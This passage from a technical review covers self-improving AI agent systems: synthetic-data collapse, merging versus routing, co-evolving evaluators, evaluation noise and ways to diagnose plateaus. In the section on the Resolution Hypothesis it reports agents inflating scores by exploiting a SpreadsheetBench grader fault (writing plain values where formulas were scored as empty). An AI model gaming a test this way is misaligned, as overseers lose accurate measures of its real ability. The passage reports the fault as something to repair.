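*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that collapse does not occur when the weight on new real data is above a threshold. Gilestro's curve has no threshold, and he regards any quoted figure as a choice of how much diversity to keep. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) sets a stricter goal, that every later model stay close to the first, and concludes that this requires exponentially less synthetic data than real data.

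Researchers also disagree about whether larger training sets can remove the remaining loss. According to *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), they generally cannot unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that with a fixed real share and growing samples, the model recovers the true distribution. Different assumptions may explain the disagreement. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's model, the source of the synthetic data improves along with its descendants, while *Strong Model Collapse* assumes synthetic data that deviate from the real distribution.

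The best mixture also depends on how much real data the operator has. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that a little synthetic data reduced a model's error when real data were scarce, but any amount increased the error when real data were plentiful.

A loop that edits only harnesses has no training pool to add real data to, but its evaluator can use real data. In Gilestro's simulation of 60 agents, a population scored only on agreement among its members converged on a wrong answer. That result follows almost by definition from the scoring rule, but it is a danger for any system whose agents grade one another without an outside check.

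### Adding other base models as proposers

*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested whether using several language models to propose candidates widens a search. The system evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another in a simulated memory. It used a MAP-Elites grid, which keeps the best program of each kind. One axis was how much of the memory a program touches, and the other was its length multiplied by how long it survives.

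In the diverse version, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each ran a separate search with 62 model calls per round. After every round, each search sent its best program to the other three, where the program became an opponent and entered the grid if its cell was empty. Donaghy and Rastogi compared this with four copies of one model set up the same way, and with one model making 250 calls per round. All three versions therefore made nearly the same number of calls per round.

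| Proposers | Cells filled | Total fitness across cells |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Four copies of one model filled slightly fewer cells than one model working alone, so running searches in parallel did not broaden the results. Different models did better because the programs they exchanged were more likely to land in an empty cell. Between 42 and 48% of programs received from a different model did so, compared with 9 to 35% of those received from a copy.

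The evidence for a gain in breadth, measured by coverage, is stronger than the evidence for a gain in quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6's search produced a program that beat or tied 85.0% of a set of human-written opponents when its partners were different models, and 82.5% when they were copies of it. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Donaghy and Rastogi made only a few runs on one game, and the caption to their total fitness graph has the four copies ahead, which contradicts their table.

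In the running example, adding base model C as a proposer would change which harness edits get written, but the agents would still run on A and B. The search can reach designs that depend on C only if some agents also run on C. Adding C also leaves fewer calls for A and B, and C may share many of their blind spots.

### Merging: averaging and routing

Merging combines trained models, so it can bring in skills from a model that someone else has fine-tuned from the same base. The usual method, *weight averaging*, sets each weight in the child to the mean of the parents' corresponding weights. If only one of *N* parents has learned a skill, the child gets 1/*N* of the weight change that produced it. A lineage that merges with one unskilled partner per generation keeps half of the change, then a quarter, then an eighth. Fleeming Jenkin raised this problem with Darwin's theory in 1867, arguing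 that if offspring are an average of their parents, a rare improvement soon disappears.

A child trained on the parents' combined output has a similar problem. If only one of ten parents shows a skill, and does so in 1% of its output, the skill appears in just 0.1% of the pool. Gilestro proves that for very rare skills, pooling gives no better chance of survival than training on one parent picked at random. With *N* parents, the skill is *N* times as likely to be in the pool as in a random parent's output, but it is also *N* times rarer there, so the two effects cancel. Pooling does protect more common skills, because the child will probably see several examples of them.

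*Routing* avoids dilution by keeping each specialist intact and sending it the questions it was trained for. On the hard puzzles described earlier, routing among three 7-billion-parameter specialists scored 0.50, while averaging them scored 0.41, no better than the best specialist alone. With a different 1.7-billion-parameter base, routing scored 0.33 and averaging scored 0.17. On easy puzzles, the averaged 7-billion-parameter model already scored perfectly on two of the three types, so dilution did no harm.

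Routing requires storing every specialist and recognising which one each question needs. It also leaves the skills in separate models, so a problem that needs two skills at once may remain unsolved. Merging can combine the skills in one model. In Gilestro's easier tests, merged models scored 0.65 against 0.59 for the best of three specialists with a small base model, and 0.87 against 0.81 with a larger one.

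### Merging over six generations

Gilestro also tested what happens when lineages merge repeatedly. Three lineages started from one frozen 1.5-billion-parameter model. In each generation, every lineage trained its adapter on one new skill, such as answering science questions, using 300 new examples and 150 from skills it had already learned. By the sixth generation, all three had learned the same six skills in different orders.

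| Merging rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge with another lineage through generation 2, then stop | 0.793 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.792 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 0.27 |

Compulsory merging with another lineage was about as accurate as never merging for three generations, then its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Optional merging was more accurate early on, at 0.68 against 0.60, but the advantage soon disappeared. The share of merges rejected under the optional rule rose from 44% in the first generation to 100% in the sixth. Merging with an ancestor reduced accuracy much less than merging with another lineage, but it was still much less accurate than never merging.

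Part of the damage came from conflicting conventions. One skill required answering a two-way choice with "yes" or "no" and another required "1" or "2", and a merged model cannot do both for the same kind of question. But this conflict does not explain when the collapse began, because accuracy still began to fall in the fourth generation when Gilestro postponed the conflicting skills to the last two. The cause could be how long the adapters had been training or how many skills they held. The experiment could not separate these two explanations.

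Merging had little chance to raise the final score, because every lineage eventually learned all six skills. A single model taught all six reached 0.80. The experiment therefore does not test merging when one lineage has a skill that the others cannot learn themselves, which is when an operator with few founders would most want to merge.

How often two parent models disagree on the same questions gives some warning of a bad merge. Across 39 pairs of specialists, the rank correlation between the parents' rate of disagreement and the accuracy lost in the merge was 0.45. The distance between their weights had no detectable relationship with the loss. In an early version of the test, the similarity of the parents' weight changes seemed the best predictor, at 0.60, but this fell to 0.03 when Gilestro added pairs that had trained on the same prompts without any conflict.

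A correlation of 0.45 is too weak to be the only basis for a merge decision, and disagreement can also mean that one parent has learned something the other hasn't. Gilestro tried to exclude these harmless disagreements by counting only those in which both parents were confident, but this did not predict the damage any better. An operator can read a sample of the disagreements to see whether one parent is wrong or the two follow different conventions. An even safer approach is to make several merges with different mixing weights, test them alongside the unmerged parent, and keep the best.

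### Higher temperature, web search and extra models

Some of the easiest changes are to the proposer. Ran and colleagues tested five in their search for drug-like molecules. In separate tests, they raised the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and let the model search the web for literature and databases. They also tried making a tenth of the proposals without reference to existing molecules, and using two models together. The fifth, MCCE, uses several models and trains one of them during the search.

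Of the 65 runs, 48 (73.8%) still showed signs that the search had become stuck on a few design principles, and the evidence was strong in 35 (53.8%). Of the 20 unmodified runs, 19 (95%) showed the same signs, so the changes may have helped somewhat.

| Method | Runs with signs of collapse | Average best score | Effective scaffolds among the best 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 19 of 20 | 4.03 | 1.9 |
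| A tenth of proposals start afresh | 17 of 20 | 4.05 | 2.4 |
| Higher temperature | 11 of 15 | 4.09 | 1.8 |
| Web search | 13 of 20 | 4.11 | 4.7 |
| Two models | 4 of 5 | 4.17 | 1.3 |
| MCCE | 3 of 5 | 4.29 | 1.7 |

The best known molecule scores 4.70, and only four of the 65 runs exceeded 4.6. Web search has the strongest evidence of reducing collapse: 13 of 20 runs collapsed with it, compared with 19 of 20 without it. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, which is still weak evidence when several methods are being compared. The two-model and MCCE results come from five runs each, and the two-model runs used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which was used in the unmodified runs.

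With two models, 64% of the proposed molecules were distinct, compared with 27% in the unmodified runs, but the best 50 were built on barely more than one scaffold. Donaghy and Rastogi's search used a grid that reserved places for different kinds of program, whereas this search reserved none for different scaffolds. That may be why adding models broadened the results in their experiment but not in this one, though the tasks and models also differed.

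### Hints that name a better principle

Ran and colleagues also gave their models a direct hint, which named a design principle from the best known solutions without revealing any molecule. Some runs received the hint from the start and others after 40% of the budget. The table gives the average best score.

| Model | No hint | Hint after 40% | Hint from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.00 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
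| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.98 | 4.49 | 4.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.09 | 3.99 | 4.02 |

With a hint, DeepSeek matched the best known score in every run, while Qwen did slightly worse than without one. But no model was consistently good or bad at using hints. In another task, the models had to pick five of the 217 points in a network so that the average state of those five tracked the average state of the whole network. The hint reduced Qwen's error by 53%, DeepSeek's by 33% and GPT-5.4's by 27%, but Sonnet did not improve.

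For GPU kernels, more detailed advice was often less useful. When runs began with a general warning that the search might settle too early, the final kernels were on average 1.17 times as fast as those from runs without a hint. The warning improved 28 of 48 runs and worsened 12. Naming the expert's strategy lowered the average to 0.83 times the speed of runs without a hint, and adding an implementation outline raised it to 1.07 times. Ran and colleagues found that a model given detailed hints could adopt the strategy but still fail to write a fast version.

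In runs without hints, the expert's strategy appeared 18 times after the search had started with something else. It was initially slower than the current best kernel in 16 cases, but in 11 of the 18 it eventually produced the fastest kernel of the run. Designs that follow a hint therefore need protection from being discarded while they are revised, too. Hints also require someone to already know a better principle, which is unlikely on an open problem.

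### Changing the tasks or the evaluator

Sometimes the population has useful variation that its evaluator does not reward. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* describes a fixed test as a ceiling, because an agent stops improving once it has learned everything the test can distinguish. Cambridge researchers and their collaborators therefore built a system in which evaluators evolve alongside the agents.

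*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides the search into phases. Within a phase, one frozen evaluator scores every agent while the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the phase, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it did better on these examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. Skipping this deletion hardly changed the ranking of agents.

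Deleting scores means testing agents again. To limit this, the system retests only the agents that the search returns to, and makes each phase longer than the last. If the phases double in length, retesting never takes more than twice as many evaluations as the search itself.

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine that used fixed evaluators. The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects parents by their descendants' results. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, their system added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests. Its best agent passed 82.1% of the tasks held back from the search, compared with 75.0% for the version with fixed evaluators. The two performed about equally at equal cost, but the version with fixed evaluators then stopped improving.

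For writing scientific papers, there was no objective test to start from. A panel of four AI reviewers, one of them from the evolving system, accepted 38.8% of that system's papers and 21.8% of the fixed system's at similar search cost. Without that reviewer, the rates were 42.0% and 25.7%, still a large difference, but no human judged the papers. In proof writing, the evolving system had no advantage early in the search. Its best later prover scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the evolving system's own grader, the prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

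The same method can change the tasks instead of the evaluator. In one experiment, agents wrote the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot, and the search evaluated each rule by how well the robot learned to walk. In the version with changing tasks, a growing obstacle appeared in the robot's path after the first phase. The researchers then tested the agents on jumping, a task neither search had used. All five runs with changing tasks produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five with a fixed task, though with so few runs the difference could be luck.

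A new evaluator can revive a neglected lineage that is still in the archive, but it cannot bring back a deleted one or add a base model. It can also be biased. One fixed-search reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues countered this bias in the evolving system by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that their predecessors had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated both kinds of paper about equally but lost some accuracy.

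Long searches are expensive, too. The evolving system needed about five times as much search as the fixed system to find its best paper writer. According to the University of Cambridge, using an open model for part of the work reduced the search cost by a factor of about 13 in one experiment, with nearly the same performance on reviewing papers. The researchers call these results preliminary.

### Choosing what to bring in

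The operator should first ask which component lacks the needed variation, then add the smallest thing that supplies it.

| What is missing | What to bring in | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A known skill, in a system that retrains its models | Real examples of that skill in every generation | Enough copies reach each child |
| A skill that another model with the same base has | Routing, or a merge if one model needs both skills | The merged model beats the unmerged parent |
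| A skill that every current base model lacks | Agents that run on another base model | The new model solves tasks the others fail |
| New ideas, where the proposer keeps reusing one | A general warning, web search or another proposer | New ideas get several revisions |
| A test that can tell good agents apart | Harder tasks or a better evaluator | The new evaluator does better on known answers |

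Real data, hints and new proposers can be combined, but adding them one at a time shows which one helped. Raising the temperature is easy to try, though the molecular runs give little reason to expect much from it.

Suppose the eight agents on base models A and B all fail a group of tasks, even with many attempts. If a short trial shows that base model C sometimes solves them, the operator can add one agent on C and reserve ten of the 40 development attempts for its lineage. If C fails too, ten development attempts on its lineage would be hard to justify, though a different model may still be worth testing. If A and C have different architectures, the operator can't merge them but can route tasks between them. Once C's lineage has used its ten attempts, the operator should keep it only if it still solves tasks that the others don't.

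## Finding out why improvement has stopped

Suppose the best score in a self-improving system has not risen for 30 generations. The population may have too few lineages left to produce new ideas, or the base model may be unable to solve the remaining tasks. The system may still be producing better agents that the evaluator is too noisy to identify. Or the best agent may already be close to the best possible score. The lack of improvement is consistent with all four explanations, and each requires a different remedy.

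### Three signs of a search stuck on a few ideas

Ran and colleagues developed a rule for detecting when a search is stuck on a few design principles. It requires all three of these signs: a large gap to a known better solution, very few effective principles among the best candidates, and a plateau that began with at least 30% of the budget unused. They set separate thresholds for each kind of problem.

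| Sign | GPU kernels | Molecules | 217-point network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | At least twice as slow as an expert's kernel | Best score below 4.3, when 4.70 is known to be possible | Error at least twice that of a published solution |
| Few principles | At most 2 effective routes among the fastest 10 | At most 3 effective scaffolds among the best 50 | At most 32 effective points across the best 50 selections |
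| Plateau | Later gains close at most 10% of the remaining gap | Later gains total at most 0.01 | Later gains cut the error by at most 1% |

All three signs together strongly support the diagnosis. A large gap with only one of the other signs usually gives limited support. Without a large gap, the rule gives no diagnosis, because a search that has found a very good solution should settle on it.

Of 161 runs on these problems, 126 (78.3%) gave at least limited support and 89 (55.3%) gave strong support.

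Two control tasks show why the gap matters, because a rule based only on diversity would have raised a false alarm in both. In one, the models had to pick four members of a network of 62 dolphins, a problem small enough for Ran's team to check every possible choice. The searches narrowed to a small group of dolphins, but each method's average error was within 5% of the best possible. The other task, run 25 times, was to write kernels for a simple normalisation step. In 24 of the runs, the fastest kernels used at most two effective routes, yet all 25 runs ended with a kernel more than twice as fast as the expert's.

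The exact percentages depend on the thresholds. Among 82 kernel runs, 49 had all three signs. Requiring only 20% of the budget to remain would raise this to 55, and requiring 50% would lower it to 36. One molecular run missed strong support because it had 3.01 effective scaffolds, just over the limit of 3.

The gap can also be partly due to luck. For molecules and the 217-point network, the reference is the best solution from 100 earlier runs, so an ordinary run could fall well short of it without anything being wrong. An open problem may have no reference, in which case the operator can use the best result from any earlier run, which at least proves there is room to improve.

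The rule also does not identify what caused the narrowing. Ran's molecular searches had about 40 effective scaffolds early on, so they did not get stuck because of a lack of initial variety. An operator who finds few principles late in a run should check how many there were early on before attributing the narrowing to the founding population.

Narrowing alone is a less reliable warning sign during a run. Ran and colleagues' detector flagged a run when recent kernel proposals had stayed on one route for two consecutive windows of 20 working kernels. Of the 41 runs it flagged, 28 went on to show all three signs, seven kept improving and six ended near the expert's speed. *ExpEvolve* (2026) describes a system that instead waits for a plateau, then checks which ideas the search depends on and requests different ones.

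### How much noise a test score contains

If an agent solves half of all tasks of a certain kind, its score on 60 of them has a standard error of √(0.25/60), or 6.5 percentage points. If two such agents are tested on separate sets of 60, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(0.25/60 + 0.25/60), or about 9 points. An edit that raises the true success rate by 4 points will therefore often appear to make the agent worse.

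The number of tasks each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain *d* at the usual 5% significance level is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/*d*²

For a gain of 4 points, *d* is 0.04, so each agent needs about 2,450 independent tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of calculation for deciding how many questions a test should have.

Testing both agents on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, on shared tasks, the difference between two models' scores has roughly the same variance as a single model's score. That reduces the standard error on 60 tasks from 9 points to 6.5 and halves the number of tasks needed for the same precision.

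| True gain | Separate tasks for each agent | Shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| 4 points | 2,450 | 1,230 |
| 10 points | 390 | 200 |
| 20 points | 100 | 50 |

With 60 shared tasks, an operator can reliably detect only gains of about 18 percentage points or more. Yan and colleagues' largest single improvements, of 17 to 19 tasks out of 60 (28 to 32 points), were well above this, but the gains from most single edits probably are not.

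Repeated attempts at each task reduce the noise further. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models tested on separate questions must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Testing both models on the same questions reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many attempts at each question reduces it to between 2 and 4. But repetition cannot make up for a small or unrepresentative set of tasks. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) calculates the number of tasks needed and can allow for shared difficulty.

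Noise can also create a plateau. Suppose 20 agents each have a true success rate of 50%. On 60 tasks, the luckiest will solve about 37. A new agent with a true success rate of 54% then has only about a 9% chance of beating that record on its first test. One lucky score flattens the curve even though the system is still producing better agents.

### The Resolution Hypothesis

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that self-improving agents often stall because they cannot identify the helpful changes among those they propose. The full study includes 1,030 runs across seven improvement methods and six models, all with frozen weights.

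In a test of whether useful proposals exist, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 100 *skills*, which are written instructions for an agent. Each skill was run 16 times on each of ten new tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of problems that agents solve through a computer's command line. The average success rate was 49.2%. Picking the best skill for each task raised the estimated rate to 61.8%, about 3.4 points higher than chance alone would produce if all the skills were equally good. The best single skill scored 57.5% over all ten tasks, but this is weaker evidence because the luckiest of 100 equally good skills could score about as high.

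In a test on another 100 skills, choosing by score picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Language models acting as judges picked the better one 45 to 49% of the time.

These errors added up over whole runs. Zeng and colleagues re-scored every version from 16 runs on Terminal-Bench, with eight attempts per task instead of one. The scores recorded during the search showed gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the re-scored changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

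The same methods did find improvements large enough to see. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, two methods raised two models' scores by 16 to 32 points. The starting agent remembered only its last two steps, and changing that setting accounted for most of the gain.

Other large gains came from faults in the tests. On SpreadsheetBench, for example, the grader treated cells containing formulas as empty, so agents scored much higher once they learned to write plain values. On the benchmarks where Zeng and colleagues could repair such faults, the repairs cut the median gain from 17.6 points to 0.8.

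The evidence that selection performed at chance level is much narrower than the whole study. It comes from one model on one benchmark, and each selection method saw only one or two attempts per skill. Even a sound rule would do badly with so little evidence. If one skill succeeds 58% of the time and another 50%, comparing a single attempt from each, with ties broken at random, picks the better skill only 54% of the time. Comparing 160 attempts from each would pick it about 93% of the time. The finding is therefore a strong argument against selecting on one attempt, but not against selecting by score in general.

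Noise also cannot explain every plateau. Ran's molecule and network searches stalled even though their scores are calculated, so repeated tests give practically the same result. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their hypothesis applies to systems that evolve programs with such reliable scores. The hypothesis is most plausible for agents whose success varies from one attempt to the next.

One remedy is to demand better evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The old and new agents attempt the same tasks, and the test ignores any task that both solve or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new agent succeeds, and halves it whenever only the old one does. The system accepts the new agent if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new agent is no better,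 the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, so the operator can check after every task and stop early.

In experiments where no real improvement was possible, the usual rule of keeping any change that scores higher accepted 13 to 21 useless changes per run, while this test accepted almost none. The experiments covered only small models and edits to their prompts. A strict test can also cause a plateau by rejecting small but real gains, so it works best with many tasks.

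### What genetic bottleneck tests can add

Biologists often have to work out whether a population has been through an unrecorded bottleneck. Their tests rely on rare variants vanishing before *H* falls much, as also happens in small founding populations. Suppose a bottleneck leaves ten agents, divided 6, 2, 1 and 1 among four types of some component, so *H* is 0.58.

If those ten then multiply to 100, their *H* is unusually high for so few types. In a long-stable population of 100 where each new variant is unlike any before it, four types would give an average *H* of about 0.43, because some of them would usually be very rare. Cornuet and Luikart (1996) analysed tests for this excess in *Description and power analysis of two tests for detecting recent population bottlenecks*.

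Luikart, Allendorf and colleagues describe a simpler check in *Distortion of allele frequency distributions provides a test for recent population bottlenecks*. In a stable population, variants with a frequency below 10% are normally the most numerous. After a bottleneck, variants with a frequency of, say, 10 to 20% may outnumber them.

Garza and Williamson's 2001 test for population bottlenecks uses stretches of DNA that vary in length. It divides the number of variants by the range of their lengths to get a ratio, *M*. If nine variants span ten units, *M* is 0.9. A bottleneck that removes four variants from the middle leaves the range unchanged and lowers *M* to 0.5. *Dynamics of Plasmodium vivax populations in border areas of the Greater Mekong*, a study of malaria parasites, treats a value below 0.68 as a sign of a bottleneck and a value above 0.80 as a sign that there was none.

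These tests miss many bottlenecks. In *The number of markers and samples needed for detecting bottlenecks*, Hoban, Gaggiotti and Bertorelle (2013) simulated a fall in effective population size from 2,500 to 100. With eight genetic markers, the excess test detected it 47% of the time and the *M* test 24%. With 50 markers, the rates were 97% and 69%. Bottlenecks were harder to detect if the population had since recovered.

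The tests work poorly on AI systems. They assume that markers are inherited independently, but an agent with one parent inherits all its components together. Thirty features of such agents may therefore provide little more evidence than one. The *M* test also needs variants that differ in length and change mostly in small steps, and code and prompts rarely do. In a population of eight, no type can have a frequency below 12.5%, so the check for missing rare variants is meaningless.

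The tests also assume that the markers have no effect on survival. Selection in an AI system often lets a few parents produce most of the children. Hoban, Mezzavilla and colleagues (2013) found in *High variance in reproductive success generates a false signature* that very unequal reproduction can look like a bottleneck even when the population size never changes. The tests could therefore confuse a selection rule that is too greedy with a population that is too small, and the two problems have different remedies.

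A bottleneck also remains detectable for only a limited time. *Naturally rare versus newly rare*, a study of Galápagos tortoises, cites Cornuet and Luikart's estimate of that time. Converted to agents with one copy of each component, the estimate is 0.25 to 2.5 generations per breeding agent, or about 2 to 20 generations for a bottleneck of eight.

An operator with complete records doesn't need these tests, because the family tree shows the number of breeding lineages directly. The reasoning behind the tests is still useful, because it implies that the number of rare design principles, counted in samples of equal size, should start to fall before *H* does. Selection can change that order, because a variant that takes over quickly displaces common and rare types alike.

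### Tests in order of cost

An operator can start by re-scoring six existing agents, such as the founder, the current best agent, two earlier leaders and two agents that the system rejected. Running each of them five times on the same 60 tasks takes 1,800 attempts, compared with 4,800 to run 80 new agents once on each task. If the leaders' gains disappear, or the rejected agents do as well as the accepted ones, the evaluator is too noisy to reliably detect gains of this size. If the gains persist on these tasks but not on new ones, the agents have adapted to the test.

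Reading a sample of the tasks that the best agent still fails can also help. On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions, Zeng and colleagues examined 100 remaining errors and attributed 36 to official answers that were wrong or ambiguous, or to agent answers that were in fact acceptable. A score that levels off at 90% may therefore be close to the highest the test allows.

The next step is to calculate the effective numbers of lineages and design principles, both early in the run and now. This needs only the system's records and some labelling. The results are easiest to interpret alongside Ran's other two signs, because low diversity near the best known solution is harmless.

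Swapping the base model costs more, and an operator can do it in two ways. One is to run the best harness on another base model without evolving it further, which tests whether the model that does the tasks is the limit. The operator needs to run each task several times, for the same reasons as in a pass@*k* comparison. A harness tuned to one model may work badly with another, so a failure after the swap is weaker evidence than a success.

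Changing the proposer instead, while keeping the agents' base model, tests whether the ideas have run out. In Ran and colleagues' experiments with the 217-point network, all five runs with DeepSeek as the proposer had all three signs of being stuck, while none of the five with Qwen did. Qwen's best selections drew on an effective number of 99 points, compared with 19 to 27 for the other three models, but Qwen's average error was still about four times that of the published solution. The choice of proposer thus had a large effect on narrowing, but avoiding narrowing was not enough to match the published solution.

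Restarting from the same founders shows how much of the result was due to chance. For each method and model, Zeng and colleagues started every run from the same agent, yet the true quality of the final agents varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 12.3 points. If some restarts end well above the original run, the founders did not hold that run back. If every restart stalls at about the same level, the cause is probably something they share, such as the founders, the proposer or the evaluator.

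A few restarts can miss a rare breakthrough. Only one of Lenski's twelve bacterial populations evolved the ability to use citrate. If a breakthrough has a one-in-twelve chance of happening in each run, an operator needs 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Restarting from different founders, with the same proposer, evaluator and budget, is the most direct test of whether the founding population is the problem, but also the most expensive. Each founder needs several runs, because a good result from a single run could be due to luck. A full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost $22,000. At that price, three runs from each of four founders would cost $264,000, so most operators would have to use shorter runs.

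### An invented example with four founders

In this invented example, an operator runs the same loop three times from each of four founders and re-scores the final agents. The table shows two ways the same twelve scores could have turned out.

| Founder | Case 1: scores (%) | Average | Case 2: scores (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 47, 53, 50 | 50.0 | 47, 53, 62 | 54.0 |
| X | 55, 51, 53 | 53.0 | 50, 48, 66 | 54.7 |
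| Y | 61, 66, 62 | 63.0 | 61, 51, 50 | 54.0 |
| Z | 50, 48, 55 | 51.0 | 55, 53, 55 | 54.3 |

The operator first calculates the variance among the three runs from each founder and averages the four variances. In case 1, this gives (9 + 4 + 7 + 13)/4 = 8.25, so runs from the same founder have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points.

The variance among the four founders' averages is 35.6. Some of this comes from variation between runs, because each average is based on only three runs. The variance between runs of the same founder is 8.25, so it contributes 8.25/3, or 2.75. Subtracting that leaves an estimated variance between founders of 32.8, a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Founders account for about 80% of the total variance of 41. If founders made no difference, differences this large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time.

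In case 2, the average variance among runs from the same founder is 48.2, while the variance among the founders' averages is 0.1. Subtracting 48.2/3 from 0.1 gives a negative number, which the operator treats as zero. These results show no sign that the choice of founder matters, but runs from one founder differ by as much as 18 points. More restarts would be a better use of the budget than more founders.

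Part of the variation between runs is test noise. If each score comes from 1,000 independent attempts, noise contributes a variance of about 2.5. Subtracting this from the variance in case 1 leaves 5.75, so the standard deviation of the agents' true quality between runs is about 2.4 points. Zeng and colleagues use the same kind of correction.

Four founders are enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it well. In case 1, the true standard deviation between founders could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points to more than 20. If founder Y differs from the others in both base model and harness, the operator also cannot tell what made it better. Combining two base models with two harnesses would also give four founders, and would let the operator compare the effect of each component.

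A system can have several of these problems at once, so the tests that need little compute are worth repeating after each remedy. The table assumes the operator has already re-scored the agents well enough to trust the differences between their scores.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier gains vanish on re-scoring, or rejected agents do as well as accepted ones | Noisy evaluator | More shared tasks, repeated attempts and a stricter rule for accepting changes |
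| Gains persist on the old tasks but vanish on new tasks or after the test is repaired | Agents have adapted to the test | Repair the test and add new tasks |
| The best result is near a known optimum, or most remaining failures are faulty tasks | Little room left to improve | Stop, or use harder tasks |
| Large gap, varied proposals, few principles among the survivors | Selection removes new ideas too early | Protect new lineages while they develop |
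| Large gap, few principles even among the proposals | Narrow proposer | Change the instruction or the proposer, or give a hint |
| The same harness solves the failed tasks on another base model | Limit of the base model | Add agents that run on the other model |
| Runs from the same founder end far apart, and founders' averages are similar | Chance events during the run | Restart several times and keep the best |
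| Runs from the same founder agree, but founders differ | Limited founding population | Add founders like the best one, or replace the weakest |
| Every founder and base model stalls at the same level, well below a known solution | Shared proposer, evaluator or budget | Change one of these at a time |
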